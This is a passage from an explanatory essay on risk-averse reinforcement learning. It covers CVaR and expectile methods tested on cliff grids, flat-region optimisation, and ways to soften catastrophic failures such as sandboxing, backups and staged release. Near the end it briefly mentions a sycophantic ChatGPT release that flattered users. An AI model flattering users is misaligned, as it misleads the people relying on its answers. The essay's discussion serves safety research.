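Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, tested risk-averse methods on a cliff grid where the agent sometimes slides towards the edge. On squares beside the cliff, each sideways move has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a fall. On part of the row above, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of sliding down one row. A route through that row has the highest expected reward, but a longer route avoids the slides. Their CVaR method, at a level of 10 per cent, learned the longer route. So did two methods based on the expectile, a related measure that also gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

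Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, used a penalty instead of CVaR. Their version of SARSA subtracts a risk score from each action's value, and the score is high when the action contributes a lot to the mismatch between the current value estimates and their targets. They tested it on cliff grids with traps that drag the agent down and averaged the results over 50 runs.

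| Grid | SARSA: return / failures | Q-learning: return / failures | Risk-averse SARSA: return / failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, fewer traps | 72 / 73 | 75 / 61 | 88 / 22 |
| 10 × 7, more traps | 70 / 197 | 84 / 78 | 90 / 30 |
| 30 × 21, more traps | −177 / 524 | 42 / 363 | 56 / 196 |

Risk aversion reduced failures here and also raised the return, so caution need not lower the reward when a less cautious policy would often fall. An earlier study, *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), designed a cliff grid so that a short, risky route and a long, safe one earned similar rewards on average. Policies trained with its method, which in effect compares policies' CVaR at every level at once, fell less often than those trained with REINFORCE. The two average returns were almost equal, at 0.484 and 0.479.

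In all these grids, the learners met the danger often enough to learn from it. Even the risk-averse SARSA agent failed at least 22 times on average. If a policy falls once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 attempts contains no falls 90 per cent of the time. The worst 5 per cent of such a sample are 50 attempts without a fall, so the estimated CVaR gives no more warning of a fall than the average does. Luo and Delage also trained a simulated lunar lander and estimated its CVaR by averaging the three worst of 15 episodes. An accident with a probability of 1 per cent would be missing from 86 per cent of such samples.

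Knowing about a rare catastrophe doesn't fully solve the problem, because CVaR multiplies the weight of any outcome by at most 1/α. At a level of 5 per cent, a one-in-a-million disaster is weighted as if its probability were 20 in a million. A lower level would give it more weight, but Luo and Delage's methods performed worse on the tasks with neural networks when the level was too low, possibly because strong caution discouraged exploration. CVaR also depends on the reward it is given, so if the proxy reward keeps rising beyond the edge, falls count among the best outcomes.

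### Looking for flat ground

An optimiser can also score each set of parameters by how well nearby sets perform. Evolution strategies average the reward over randomly altered copies of a policy. On the dial, if the copies vary around the current setting with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best centre is 0.85, which leaves the same margin as for execution noise of that size. Another approach maximises the reward of the worst neighbour. If the neighbours are all settings within 0.1, the best choice is 0.9.

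Checking every neighbour of a large network is impossible, so the common method of sharpness-aware minimisation uses the local slope to estimate which one is worst. On the bare dial, this estimate is wrong. At 0.99 the reward slopes upwards, so the method places the worst neighbour at 0.89. The slope there is still 1, so the method moves the setting up and over the edge. It checks behind the policy, but Sullivan and colleagues found their cliffs ahead of it, along the gradient. Random copies, by contrast, would sometimes land beyond the edge.

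Tests published in 2026 gave mixed results. Evolved policies tolerated larger random changes than policies trained with PPO, but the penalty that Jabs and colleagues tested made returns more stable on one task and less stable on another. Rahn and colleagues found stable robot policies that earned about as much reward as unstable ones, so policies in flat regions need not earn much less.

A flat region of the proxy can still contain a cliff in the true reward. Robustness to changes in a policy's parameters also differs from robustness to changes in its environment, because a policy may behave identically after small changes to its network and still walk one square from the lava.

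### Making the fall less costly

Designers who cannot find the edge may be able to reduce the penalty for going over it. The table shows the expected reward on the noisy dial, with a standard deviation of 0.05, for penalties of 10 and 1.

| Aim | Expected reward, fall costs 10 | Expected reward, fall costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | −0.80 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | −4.52 | −0.02 |
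| 1.50 | −10 | −1 |

A smaller drop gives almost no benefit to a designer who already knows the best aim. It helps most when the aim is badly wrong, as it may be when the proxy is flawed or nobody knows where the edge is. Unlike the other methods, reducing the drop therefore helps after the policy has crossed the edge. Ferrari and Sigmund's frames, which carry more load after they start to buckle, are a structural example. For AI systems, designers can run an agent in a sealed environment, keep backups of whatever it may alter, or release it to a few users first. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT might have influenced far fewer decisions if OpenAI had released it to a small share of users for longer.

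The harm from some catastrophes is hard to reduce because it is irreversible, as when a patient dies or a fish stock goes extinct. Safeguards can also fail when people are relying on them, as when a mistake left Anthropic's models connected to the internet during security tests.

A smaller drop can also lead an optimiser to take more risks. If training uses the lower penalty of 1, the best margin on the dial shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12, and the frequency of falls rises from about one in 700 attempts to one in 110. Designers can avoid this by training with the original penalty of 10 even after they have softened the real fall. The policy then keeps the wider margin and gives up less than 0.02 of expected reward.
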